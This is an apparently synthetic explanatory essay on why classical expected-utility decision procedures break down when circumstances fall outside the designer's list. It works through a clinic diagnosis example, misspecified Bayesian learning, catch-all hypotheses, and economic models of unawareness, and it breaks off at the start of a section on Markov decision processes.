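# Why classical decision procedures fail when circumstances change unexpectedly, and the supervision they need

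## What a classical decision procedure is and why it is called brittle

Decision theory is the study of how a person or other agent should choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard form is expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in 1944 for gambles with known odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the person choosing must supply the odds from her own beliefs. Economists, statisticians and builders of decision software have relied on it ever since.

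To apply the theory, the designer of a classical decision procedure lists in advance the available options, the possible states of the world and the outcome of each combination, then assigns probabilities to the states and values to the outcomes. The procedure picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Critics call such procedures brittle, meaning that they may do well under the conditions the designer allowed for but sharply worse outside them. The criticism is aimed at what the designer has to write down, since hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic.

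### The five ingredients

An option is something the decision maker can do. A state is one of the ways the world might be, and exactly one state in the model is true. An outcome is what follows from a given option in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk in uncertain weather. Going without an umbrella makes for a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable, wet one if it rains, while taking the umbrella makes for a merely comfortable stroll either way. Finally, the model assigns each state a probability, which expresses how strongly the decision maker believes that state is the true one, and each outcome a utility, which expresses how much she wants it.

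Utilities need more than a ranking of outcomes, because an average only makes sense if the distances between the numbers are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured those distances with lotteries. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, an outcome has utility 0.75 if someone is indifferent between it and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the best outcome and a one-quarter chance of the worst.

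The expected utility of an option is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where a is the option, P(s) is the probability of state s, u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a leads to in s, and the sum runs over every state in the model.

The statistician Dennis Lindley turned this into a procedure, which *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 1991) quotes as the classical position. Lindley says that we must express the uncertainties as probabilities, must express the consequences of each course of action as utilities, and must take the decision with the greatest expected utility.

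One reason to accept the "must" is a theorem of Savage's. His axioms for preferences require, among other things, that a person can compare any two options, that her preferences do not run in circles, and that she ignores states in which the two options she is comparing lead to the same outcome. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximized expected utility. But the theorem takes the sets of states and outcomes as given, and it does not cover how to draw them up.

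### An example: the clinic

Suppose a clinic uses such a procedure for patients with stomach complaints. (The numbers are invented.) The designer listed two causes, ulcer and cancer, and from past patients she gave ulcer a probability of 0.9 and cancer 0.1. These are the priors, the probabilities before anyone has examined the patient. There are two options, to operate or to treat with drugs, and she settled on these utilities:

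| | Ulcer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Treat with drugs | 1 | 0 |

Operating on an ulcer patient yields 0.4 less utility than the right treatment, and so does giving drugs to a cancer patient. Since the two mistakes are equally bad, operating is better when the probability of cancer exceeds 0.5. If the designer thought missing a cancer was three times as bad as operating needlessly, the threshold would be 0.25. Based only on the prior probabilities, operating has an expected utility of 0.58 and drugs 0.9, so the patient gets drugs.

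Now the examination turns up a particular pattern of findings. The designer's records put the probability of this pattern at 0.001 in a patient with an ulcer and 0.02 in a patient with cancer. Bayes' rule is the formula for changing the probabilities of the listed causes after an observation:

P(cancer | findings) = P(findings | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(findings)

The denominator is the total probability of the findings under the model, which is 0.9 × 0.001 for ulcer plus 0.1 × 0.02 for cancer, or 0.0029. The numerator is the cancer term, 0.002. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.002 / 0.0029, or about 0.69, and that of ulcer is about 0.31. Operating now has an expected utility of 0.46 and drugs only 0.31, so the procedure selects operating.

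This reasoning is sound if the patient has one of the two diseases and the numbers are accurate. However, only the ratio of 0.02 to 0.001 affects the answer. If the pattern were ten times as common under both diseases, the result would still be 0.69. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, so a third cause that the designer omitted gets none, however well it would explain the findings.

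Real programs have worked in much the same way as the toy clinic. Fox had earlier tested a simple Bayesian program on the records of some 400 patients with gastrointestinal disease, and Fox and Krause report that it got the diagnosis right about 70 percent of the time. Every patient in the database had been reliably diagnosed with one of five conditions, so this was a fair test of how well the program told those five apart, but it could not have shown what the program would do with a patient who had any other condition.

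### The charge

John Fox and Paul Krause built decision software for doctors at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. They objected that classical theory covers only one step of a longer process. Before anyone can weigh options, somebody has to notice that a decision is needed, work out what the options are and look for information. Theorists had concentrated on the weighing and had taken the purpose of a decision "entirely for granted".

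In one medical example, a program uses a fixed graph showing which diseases produce which findings. The patient then turns out to be taking a drug that can cause the observed abnormality as a side effect. A doctor who learns this may well redraw the graph. Adjusting the probabilities in the old graph is not enough, because the drug isn't in it.

According to Fox and Krause, practical environments can develop in far more ways than anyone can allow for when structuring a decision beforehand. This had not caused more trouble because the programs were aids, and knowledgeable users could supervise the decision critically. A user who knew about the drug would disregard the program's advice. Fox and Krause considered the theory's omission of this supervision serious, because a system that has to work alone has no such user. They illustrated what such a system would need with HOMER, a simulated submersible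 ordered to collect a package from a pier. When it finds a large ship across its course, it has to recognize what the ship means for its plan and make a new one.

This is at most suggestive evidence of brittleness, because Fox and Krause did not measure a drop in performance outside the designed range. They offer a general observation about environments, which is hard to deny, and a remark about how people supervised the programs of the day. They also acknowledge in a note that other researchers were already working on the fixed diagrams. The remark about supervision applies equally to the rule-based expert systems of the time, which also relied on watchful users, so it does not by itself favor another method, such as the weighing of qualitative arguments that Fox later developed. It does establish that a decision aid's good record is due to both the program and its user.

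Two decades later, Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) extended the complaint to psychology and engineering in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*. They say these fields also tend to treat a decision as a choice among predefined options. Their example is a patient, Joan Smith, who is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason. Someone must recognize that this calls for an explanation before candidate diagnoses can be proposed and weighed. If the doctor settles on a gastric ulcer, the next decision is how to treat it, and the treatment may lead to observations that overturn the diagnosis. In the clinic example, most of this work was done before the table of utilities existed.

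Researchers in qualitative decision theory, a branch of artificial intelligence that works with rough preferences and beliefs as well as exact numbers, made a similar point in the 1990s. A spacecraft exploring the solar system, or a robot cleaning under a child's bed, will get into situations its builders never considered. It then has to formulate the decision as well as solve it, possibly with new preferences. Classical theory offers no guidance on choosing in unforeseen circumstances or on changing the assumptions behind a decision. A man might tell his financial planner that he wants to retire at 60, find when she asks why that he has no good reason, and drop the idea. His preferences have changed, apparently for the better, but no formula for maximizing expected utility describes the change.

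Human decision analysts cope by drafting a set of options, states and numbers, comparing the results with their own judgment and the client's, and redrafting, many times in a complicated case. Defenders of the procedure can fairly say that no competent analyst treats the first list as final, but the analyst does this redrafting outside the formula. A machine that runs the formula without an analyst therefore keeps using the last draft it was given.

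### Savage's small worlds

Savage would have agreed with much of this. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought there was some truth in both, but he built his theory on the first. A person who looks before she leaps considers every course her life might take and decides now what she would do in each. His son, Sam Savage (2020), quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He meant the theory for what he called small worlds, decision problems whose relevant possibilities one can examine in advance.

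A classical decision procedure fails in the two examples for different reasons. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine everything that can happen on the board, but nobody can work through all the possibilities. Nobody has such a set of rules for a picnic. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which is hard to reconcile with Savage's remark about chess. It is perhaps safest to say that a world can be too large to list or too large to examine, and that a procedure that must do both has trouble in either case.

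Binmore mainly wants to explain why Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. His answer depends on where the prior comes from. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, not that her beliefs be accurate. On Binmore's reading, consistency is worth having because of the work it takes to reach it. Alice, his decision maker, starts with gut feelings and asks what she would believe after living through each possible future course of events. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to the judgments she trusts more, until they are consistent. After this "massaging", as Binmore calls it, her beliefs about every possible future can be derived from a single prior.

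Bayes' rule is then bookkeeping that saves Alice from having to remember each conclusion she has already reached. The usual account runs in the opposite order, with Alice starting from a prior and calculating her later beliefs from it. The rule has authority only if she has actually reached those conclusions. In the clinic, the designer would have had to imagine every pattern of findings and every piece of news about a patient, including what medicines he takes, and decide what she would conclude from each. If she did, 0.69 sums up her considered judgment. If she did not, and something turns up that she never thought about, she has good reason to think again, and may well reverse comparisons that Bayes' rule would have preserved. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Newton ought to have explored in advance the possibility of a photon being in two places at once.

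Binmore's earlier paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, calls a world small if people can always consider the consequences of a choice before they act, and large if some problems cannot be worked through until they arise. Binmore adds that the second half of Savage's book tries different ideas for large worlds, and that the few who know of it usually judge it a failure. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* treats a world as small when the decision maker already has the table of states, actions and consequences, and calls the dangers of using small-world methods anywhere else "Savage's problem".

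### The view that the axioms bind everywhere

Binmore opposed what he takes to be the orthodoxy in economics, that Savage's axioms always apply and that rational learning is nothing more than updating by Bayes' rule. Lindley (1987) argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged supporters of other methods to find anything those methods could do that probability could not do better. He describes the Bayesian approach in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* as a complete framework for inference and for decision-making, so long as the decisions are "non-competitive".

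One can hold the universal view and still accept that people get surprised. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Savage's theory doesn't specify what the states are. They might be all the logically possible states, those that a modeler recognizes, or those that the decision maker recognizes. If they are all the logically possible states, none is ever missing and the axioms can apply everywhere, but no one can write down the full list. A procedure runs on a list that somebody wrote down, so the universal view could be correct as an ideal of rationality and still not protect the clinic's patients.

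Lindley's challenge also seems to miss Fox and Krause's worry, which was about propositions that nobody had stated. The rivals he tested were fuzzy logic, which lets statements be true to a degree, and belief functions, which are similar to probabilities but follow looser rules. Even if he beat both, that would settle only how to express doubt about a proposition once somebody has stated it.

Sam Savage offers a more modest defense. He agrees that it is naive to model large worlds the way one models small ones, but he thinks small models are still worth having, much as a paper airplane teaches something true about flight. An accountant has to know that 1 + 1 = 2, though knowing it is not enough to be an accountant, and a good one also watches for fraud. Binmore holds a similar view. He considers Bayesian decision theory arguably as good a modeling tool as any, and he accepts a prior that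 people defend on the ground that similar priors worked well in similar cases. By that standard, the clinic's 0.9 and 0.1 would be acceptable as long as the new patients resemble the old ones.

### Unlikely events and unforeseen events

A careful designer can deal with surprises by giving strange possibilities small probabilities, but this works only for the possibilities on her list. Suppose cancer had a prior of only 0.001 in the clinic. One finding that is 20 times as likely under cancer as under ulcer raises it to about 0.02. A second independent finding of the same strength raises it to 0.29, and a third to 0.89. Three observations are enough to reverse the procedure's near certainty that the patient did not have cancer.

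No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by another number and the result is always zero. Savage uses the term "null event" for an event that the decision maker is certain will not happen. Given such an event, the decision maker is indifferent between all her options. Lindley suggests that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. This is sensible advice to a designer, who can replace each zero on her list with a small positive number.

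If an event is missing from a decision maker's list of possibilities, her model gives it no probability, not even zero, so she has no probability to raise when she sees evidence for it. Philosophers and economists call her condition unawareness. An unforeseen event need not be rare. If the designer of a clinic's procedure forgot a common complaint, half the people in the waiting room might have it. The complaint is unforeseen relative to the model, and another doctor may know all about it.

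A missing disease is only one example. Novelty can enter a classical decision procedure through any of these:

- States: the patient has a disease that is not on the list.
- Probabilities: the list is right, but cancer has become more common among the people who come to the clinic.
- Options: a new treatment or a new test becomes available.
- Values: an outcome turns out to matter in a way that the utilities ignore.
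- Other players: patients, insurers or referring doctors change what they do, perhaps because they have learned how the procedure decides.

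## Events missing from the list of possibilities

Suppose some of the clinic's patients take a painkiller that irritates the stomach and often produces the same findings that led the procedure to choose surgery. The designer did not think of painkillers when she drew up her list. Although its arithmetic will be correct, the procedure will send some of these patients for an operation they do not need.

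### How Bayes' rule divides the probability

The clinic's calculation used Bayes' rule to divide the products for ulcer and cancer, 0.0009 and 0.002, by their total. That total should be the probability of the findings from any cause, but it includes only the causes in the model. When the evidence counts against ulcer, the probability that ulcer loses therefore goes to cancer, even though cancer explains the findings badly, since only 2 in 100 cancer patients show this pattern.

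The designer now adds the painkiller's side effect as a third cause. She gives it a prior of 0.02 and scales the other two priors down in proportion. Half of the patients with the side effect show the pattern.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of the findings | Product | Probability after the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 0.882 | 0.001 | 0.00088 | 0.07 |
| Cancer | 0.098 | 0.02 | 0.00196 | 0.15 |
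| Side effect | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The probability of cancer falls from 0.69 to 0.15. If the designer values both treatments for a side-effect patient as she does for an ulcer patient, operating now has an expected utility of 0.57 and drugs 0.85, so drugs become the better choice. This overvalues the ulcer drugs, because this patient needs to stop taking the painkiller. But drugs remain the better choice as long as their utility for him is above about 0.64, compared with 0.6 for a needless operation.

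The side effect can change the decision even if it is rare. It makes the findings 25 times as likely as cancer does, so a prior of 0.0022, or about one patient in 450, is enough. The original calculation correctly compared ulcer with cancer, since the odds between those two are 2.2 to 1 in favor of cancer with or without the third cause. The mistake was to assume that the more likely of the two was the probable diagnosis.

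In the 1950s, the economist G. L. S. Shackle objected that probabilities presuppose an exhaustive list of possibilities (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012, *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*). If someone has spread her belief over five hypotheses and a sixth turns up, she has to lower the probabilities of the other five. This correction is usually small before the evidence comes in. Adding the side effect before the examination, for example, lowers the probability of cancer by only 0.002. But after the evidence is taken into account, an omitted hypothesis that seemed negligible can have most of the probability.

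Evidence can overwhelmingly favor one hypothesis over another even when a better explanation is missing from the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. All five strips come out positive. If she began undecided between the two hypotheses, she should now consider the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. Then it occurs to her that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior probability as the careless kitchen, it is now 3,125 times as probable. The odds of three million to one were correct for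 the two original hypotheses, but she still knows almost nothing about whether the kitchen is careless.

### Probabilities of zero

The designer might instead have thought of painkillers but given their side effect a prior of zero. No findings could then raise that probability.

Lindley advised against assigning probabilities of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite a strong form of this advice, Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The clinic's designer broke the rule even though she gave both diseases a positive prior. Her priors of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, so she was certain that every patient had one disease or the other.

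Evidence can have probability zero too. Imagine a blood reading that no ulcer or cancer patient in the records ever had, for which the designer entered a zero under both diseases. Then a patient comes in with that reading. Both products are zero, and so is their total, and Bayes' rule asks for zero divided by zero. This has no answer because conditional probability is a ratio: P(cancer | reading) is the number which, multiplied by P(reading), gives the probability of cancer and the reading together. When both of those are zero, every number fits. (The same gap opens in a game when a player makes a move to which the others had given no chance.)

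Binmore mentions that Rényi, Popper and others considered systems in which all probabilities are conditional from the start, so they need not obey the usual ratio formula. In such a system the designer could say in advance what to believe after an "impossible" reading, but only if she had thought of that reading.

Division by zero at least stops the program, and somebody will probably look into it. If the designer follows the advice against zeros and enters 0.0001 for the reading under both diseases, the program continues without warning. Because the two values are equal, the procedure leaves the probabilities of the diseases at 0.9 and 0.1 and prescribes drugs.

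### Learning when every hypothesis is false

More data may not reveal that the list omits a possibility. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true, and they have a fairly complete account of what Bayes' rule does with such a model over time.

Suppose the clinic tests a new ulcer drug. The designer lists two possible cure rates, 0.2 and 0.6, and considers them equally probable, but the true rate is 0.5. Each cure triples the odds in favor of 0.6, because 0.6 is three times 0.2. Each failure halves them, because the chance of failure is 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under the other. One cure and one failure together therefore multiply the odds by 1.5. The clinic should expect 25 cures and 25 failures among 50 patients, so the procedure will typically give odds of about 25,000 to 1 (1.5 to the 25th power) in favor of 0.6, which is false. With only 20 cures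 the odds would be about 3 to 1, but chance variation of this sort averages out as the number of patients grows. After 100 patients with 50 cures, the odds exceed 600 million to 1.

The general result uses a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the truth, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

P is the true distribution of outcomes, Q is the distribution according to the hypothesis, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The divergence is the average amount per observation by which the log probability under P exceeds the log probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the drug trial, with natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.020 for the rate 0.6 and 0.223 for the rate 0.2. Each patient shifts the log odds toward 0.6 by the difference, 0.203, on average. Fifty patients shift them by about 10.14, which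 corresponds to odds of about 25,000 to 1.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the probability ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the model contains the truth, it is the only such hypothesis and the learner finds it, but otherwise the learner becomes certain of the least wrong hypothesis available. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families of hypotheses and gave conditions that determine how fast the probability gathers near the best-fitting ones.

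Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the clinic's old drug cures 40 percent of patients, the new one is better whether it cures 50 percent or 60 percent, so the false belief does no harm. If the old drug cures 55 percent, the clinic switches to a worse drug and loses about five cures per hundred patients. The clinic also has little reason to reconsider, because at odds of 600 million to 1 another trial looks like a waste of money.

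The procedure can also swing between hypotheses indefinitely instead of becoming certain of the least wrong one. If the listed rates are changed to 0.4 and 0.6, they fit a true rate of 0.5 equally badly. Each cure then multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The procedure favors 0.6 by about 130 to 1 whenever cures lead by twelve, and favors 0.4 by as much whenever failures lead by twelve. Both will keep happening as long as the clinic keeps counting. Berk gives an example of this kind of failure, in which the probability never settles among the best-fitting hypotheses.

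Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, asks which explanation beliefs settle on when a model has a continuous range of hypotheses and many of them fit equally well. In one example, a worker with a stalled career can conclude that she has no ability, or that she has ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. The data cannot distinguish the two. Jin proves that the worker's beliefs still settle on the first, even if her model contains the truth, because the first explanation needs one coincidence rather than two and more hypotheses close to it fit almost as well. An explanation may therefore prevail because of how the designer parameterized the possibilities, and an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which one prevails.

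*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that convergence to the closest hypothesis can fail even in a model as ordinary as linear regression when it is misspecified. The stated margins of error also become unreliable. A Bayesian procedure can report a range that it gives a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports that, under misspecification, such ranges can contain the true value at a rate arbitrarily far from the stated probability, even where the model can identify that value.

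A procedure that acts on its beliefs also influences the data it gets. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that the closest hypothesis then depends on the mix of actions the learner has taken so far. For example, a clinic that mostly operates sees different follow-up results from one that mostly prescribes drugs. The results of operating may favor a hypothesis that recommends drugs, while the results of drugs favor one that recommends operating. Jin credits the economist Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a misspecified learner can keep switching back and forth in this way forever.

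### Adding "something else" to the list

A designer will probably want to add "something else" to the list of possibilities, and Cromwell's rule seems to require it. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. It means that none of the other hypotheses on the list is true, so adding it makes the list exhaustive by definition.

To use the new line, the designer has to fill it in. Suppose she gives "something else" the same prior of 0.02 that she gave the side effect. She then has to estimate how probable the findings are under it, and the answer depends heavily on that estimate.

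| Probability of the findings under "something else" | Probability of cancer | Probability of "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

She could estimate the probability for ulcer by counting patients. For "something else", she needs an average over painkillers, appendicitis and every other cause, including diseases that nobody has described yet, weighted by how common each one is.

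The utilities raise the same problem. If the unlisted patients mostly have appendicitis, operating is right for them and might be given a utility of 1, with 0 for drugs. With the numbers in the last row, operating then has an expected utility of 0.88 and drugs 0.07. If the unlisted patients are mostly ill from painkillers, the figures are 0.57 and 0.85, as before. The formula still produces a decision, but that decision depends almost entirely on numbers the designer made up.

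Some catch-alls, however, can be given sound figures. A clinic with good records may know that 2 percent of its past patients turned out to have neither disease, how many of those showed the pattern, and how they fared under each treatment. It can use those records to fill in the line, provided that future unlisted causes resemble past ones. That assumption is reasonable for a mixture of familiar complaints but poor for a new drug or a new infection. A rough bound may also be enough. If the designer values each treatment the same for unlisted patients as for ulcer patients, operating remains the better choice as long as the probability of "something else" after the findings is below about 0.28. She might be confident that it is without being able to name a figure.

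Wenmackers and Romeijn propose leaving the numbers out, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They build on the philosopher Abner Shimony, who in 1970 recommended including a catch-all without giving it a numerical prior. One version of their proposal, the "vocal" one, puts symbols where the numbers would go. If τ is the prior of the catch-all and x is the unknown probability of the findings under it, the clinic's calculation becomes

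P(cancer | findings) = (1 − τ) × 0.002 / ((1 − τ) × 0.0029 + τx)

If the cause may be missing from the list, the probability of cancer could be anything from just under 0.69 down to nearly zero. The odds of cancer against ulcer are still 2.2 to 1 because the unknowns cancel. The "silent" version drops the symbols for the unknowns and makes every statement conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses, so cancer has a probability of 0.69 if the cause is on the list.

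"New Theory about Old Evidence" recommends using the silent version of open-minded Bayesianism most of the time and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis comes up. In its example, a food inspector already has five positive test results when she thinks of the hypothesis "contaminated strips". She separates it from the catch-all, which covers every hypothesis not yet listed, gives it a prior after the fact and works out how well it explains the five results. Standard Bayesianism doesn't allow this, because she has already updated on those results and it has no place for a hypothesis that wasn't there when she started.

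Their scheme also addresses the philosopher John Earman's worry about new theories being "shaven off" from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts with a prior of 0.02 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about 0.00002 and is unlikely to overtake the older theories. This cannot happen if the catch-all has no definite prior.

The scheme cannot give a probability for cancer. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this openly, since their agent learns only what to believe on the temporary supposition that the truth is on her list. That may be enough for comparing scientific theories. But the clinic has to choose between operating and prescribing, and the expected utility of each depends on how probable it is that the cause is not on the list. The clinic can still calculate which treatment is better if the cause is on the list, but somebody has to judge whether it is safe to suppose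 so for this patient. The model also does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis, though Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that evidence that is very improbable under every listed hypothesis might prompt it, as happened to the inspector.

A standard Bayesian whose list contains the truth is guaranteed to converge on it eventually. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of Bayesianism loses this guarantee, and offers a "forward-looking" variant that keeps a form of it. The problem may arise because someone who can add hypotheses after seeing the data can always invent one that fits perfectly, and then another when that one fails.

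### Why one list cannot represent unawareness

The catch-all is an attempt to include in the model the possibility that something was left out. Economists have asked the more basic question of whether a standard model can describe a person who is unaware of something. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) distinguishes unawareness from two milder conditions, risk and ambiguity. In both, a person knows the possibilities, but she can assign them probabilities under risk and has trouble doing so under ambiguity. Under unawareness, some possibilities have never occurred to her.

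In the usual model an event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible. Some economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting her draw too few conclusions from what she sees. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) discusses an example with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night there is no sound. Holmes infers that nobody came in, while Watson infers nothing and still considers all three states possible (a burglar, a strange dog or no intruder). He does not know that there was a burglar, and he does not know that he doesn't know it, so he seems to be unaware of the matter.

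However, Watson is in this condition only in the state where nobody came in, so in the model "Watson is unaware of the burglar" and "nobody came in" are the same event. The same calculation shows that he is aware of that event. He is therefore aware of being unaware of the burglar in particular, which makes no sense.

Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They require three things of unawareness:

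- Plausibility: if a person is unaware of an event, she does not know that it is true, and she does not know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a specific event.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These describe someone who has failed to think of a possibility, not someone who has heard of it without understanding it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in this sense, although if somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized she didn't know.

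The usual model also assumes necessitation, which means that a person knows whatever is true in every state. With this assumption added, the model contradicts itself if the clinic's designer is unaware of the painkiller effect.

1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of it.
2. Let N be the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of the painkiller effect". By plausibility, applied to her own unawareness, she does not know N.
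3. By KU introspection, N is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, she knows N, which contradicts step 2.

So she cannot be unaware of the painkiller effect, or of anything else. Dropping necessitation does not help much. If she merely knows all the consequences of what she knows, then being unaware of one thing means knowing nothing. If being aware of a statement means knowing the obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself, then being unaware of one thing means knowing nothing and being unaware of everything.

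The theorem is about knowledge, but Schipper points out that standard models of probabilistic belief also satisfy necessitation. The clinic's procedure does so by assigning a probability of 1 to its whole list of possibilities.

Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to the two roles of a state in the usual model. A state is the analyst's description of a way the world might be, and also a description in the mind of the person the analyst is modeling. If she has never thought of painkillers, the states in her mind should not mention them.

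Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. The proof assumes that the three requirements hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what the person considers possible, but the arguments for the requirements support them only in the situations the analyst wants to describe. They construct a three-state model in which all three requirements hold at the real state, necessitation holds everywhere, and the person is still unaware of something.

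This seems right as a criticism of the proof, but they also found a shorter argument for a similar conclusion. Assume that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In the usual model, A is the same event as "A and something that is always true", so a person who is aware of any event is also aware of the event that is always true. That event is the negation of the event that is always false, so she is aware of the always-false event too. The always-false event is the same as "the always-false event and B" for any B, so she is aware of every event. The assumptions need to hold only at the real state.

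Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by denying that being aware of a conjunction always means being aware of its parts. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it, and argue that the assumption fails for at least some of these. The distinction is also useful for the clinic example. A colleague's remark would have been enough for the designer, who understood painkillers but wasn't thinking of them. It would not have helped the doctor in the 1940s, although the procedure makes the same mistake in both cases.

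### Using several lists at once

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) replaces the single list of possibilities with a family of state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper illustrates the idea with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. Two events could change that value: a lawsuit would lower it by $20, and an innovation would raise it by $20. The owner is aware only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation.

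The richest space has four states, one for each combination of whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. Below it are two spaces, one covering only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation, and at the bottom is a space with a single state that covers neither. Removing some of the facts from a richer state gives a poorer one. Whatever the true state, the states that the owner considers possible lie in the lawsuit space, which leaves out the innovation, so he is unaware of it.

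In the new model, an event can be true in a state, false in it, or impossible to express there. The statement N now holds only in states whose vocabulary includes painkillers, and the designer knows N only if she is aware of painkillers. The proof therefore fails at its last step, because her not knowing N no longer contradicts anything.

Other repairs keep more of the original model. Dekel and colleagues sketched one themselves, adding states in which a statement may be neither true nor false. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) uses a single space of incomplete states and escapes the theorem by slightly weakening one of its main axioms. Mathematics can clearly describe unawareness, so the theorem is best read as a limit on what the standard list of states can represent.

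The clinic fits the several-space model less well than the firm does. In Schipper's version of the model (*Preference-Based Unawareness*, 2011), every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each poorer one, and whatever a person knows is true. The buyer's picture leaves out the lawsuit, but nothing in it is false. The clinic's list is false for a patient with an irritated stomach and neither disease, who has no counterpart on it. Adding a state for "neither" would include him but bring back the catch-all and its missing numbers.

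The same work by Schipper describes how unawareness would show up in choices. If a person is certain that an event will not happen, she does not care what a bet pays if it does happen, but she cares a great deal what it pays if it doesn't. If she is unaware of the event, she is indifferent to both. A designer who had considered painkillers and ruled them out would gladly bet against them, while the actual designer, who was unaware of them, would be indifferent to the bet.

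In principle, an observer can use this difference to detect someone else's unawareness, but only an observer who already has the event in mind can offer the bet. Similarly, only an analyst who knows about both the lawsuit and the innovation can draw the diagram of the firm. The buyer's part of the diagram doesn't include the lawsuit, so a procedure running on that part would value the firm at $100 or $120 a share, but never at $80.

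## Changes in the probabilities when every possibility is listed

Suppose the clinic's list is complete, so that every patient has either an ulcer or cancer. The procedure can still go wrong if the proportions change. Say a screening program elsewhere in town starts to catch most cancers early, and the share of the clinic's new patients who have cancer falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. The procedure still uses the old prior, so it gives a patient with the usual pattern of findings a 0.69 probability of cancer and selects surgery. With the right prior, the probability would be 0.45, and drugs would be the better choice.

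The harm per patient is small, because operating has a true expected utility of 0.51 for these patients, compared with 0.55 for drugs. When utilities run from 0 to 1, moving a share ε of the probability from some states to others changes the expected utility of any option by at most ε. A slight change in the probabilities can therefore reverse a decision only between options that were nearly equal.

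This reassurance holds for a single decision. Errors can cause far greater losses when each decision affects the situation in which the next one arises.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A state here is a situation that can change from one step to the next, such as "the pump is running", whereas the clinic's states were fixed facts about a patient.

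A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value is the expected total of the rewards it brings, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away has a weight of γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, the value of a state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) × V(s′)

where r(s) is the reward in s under the policy, P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all states. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 its value is 100. This number is also the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

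The procedure finds the best policy by picking, in each state, the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted future value. This is expected utility maximization with whole plans as the options. The designer usually estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often the process moved from one state to another in the past.

### How far a policy's value can move

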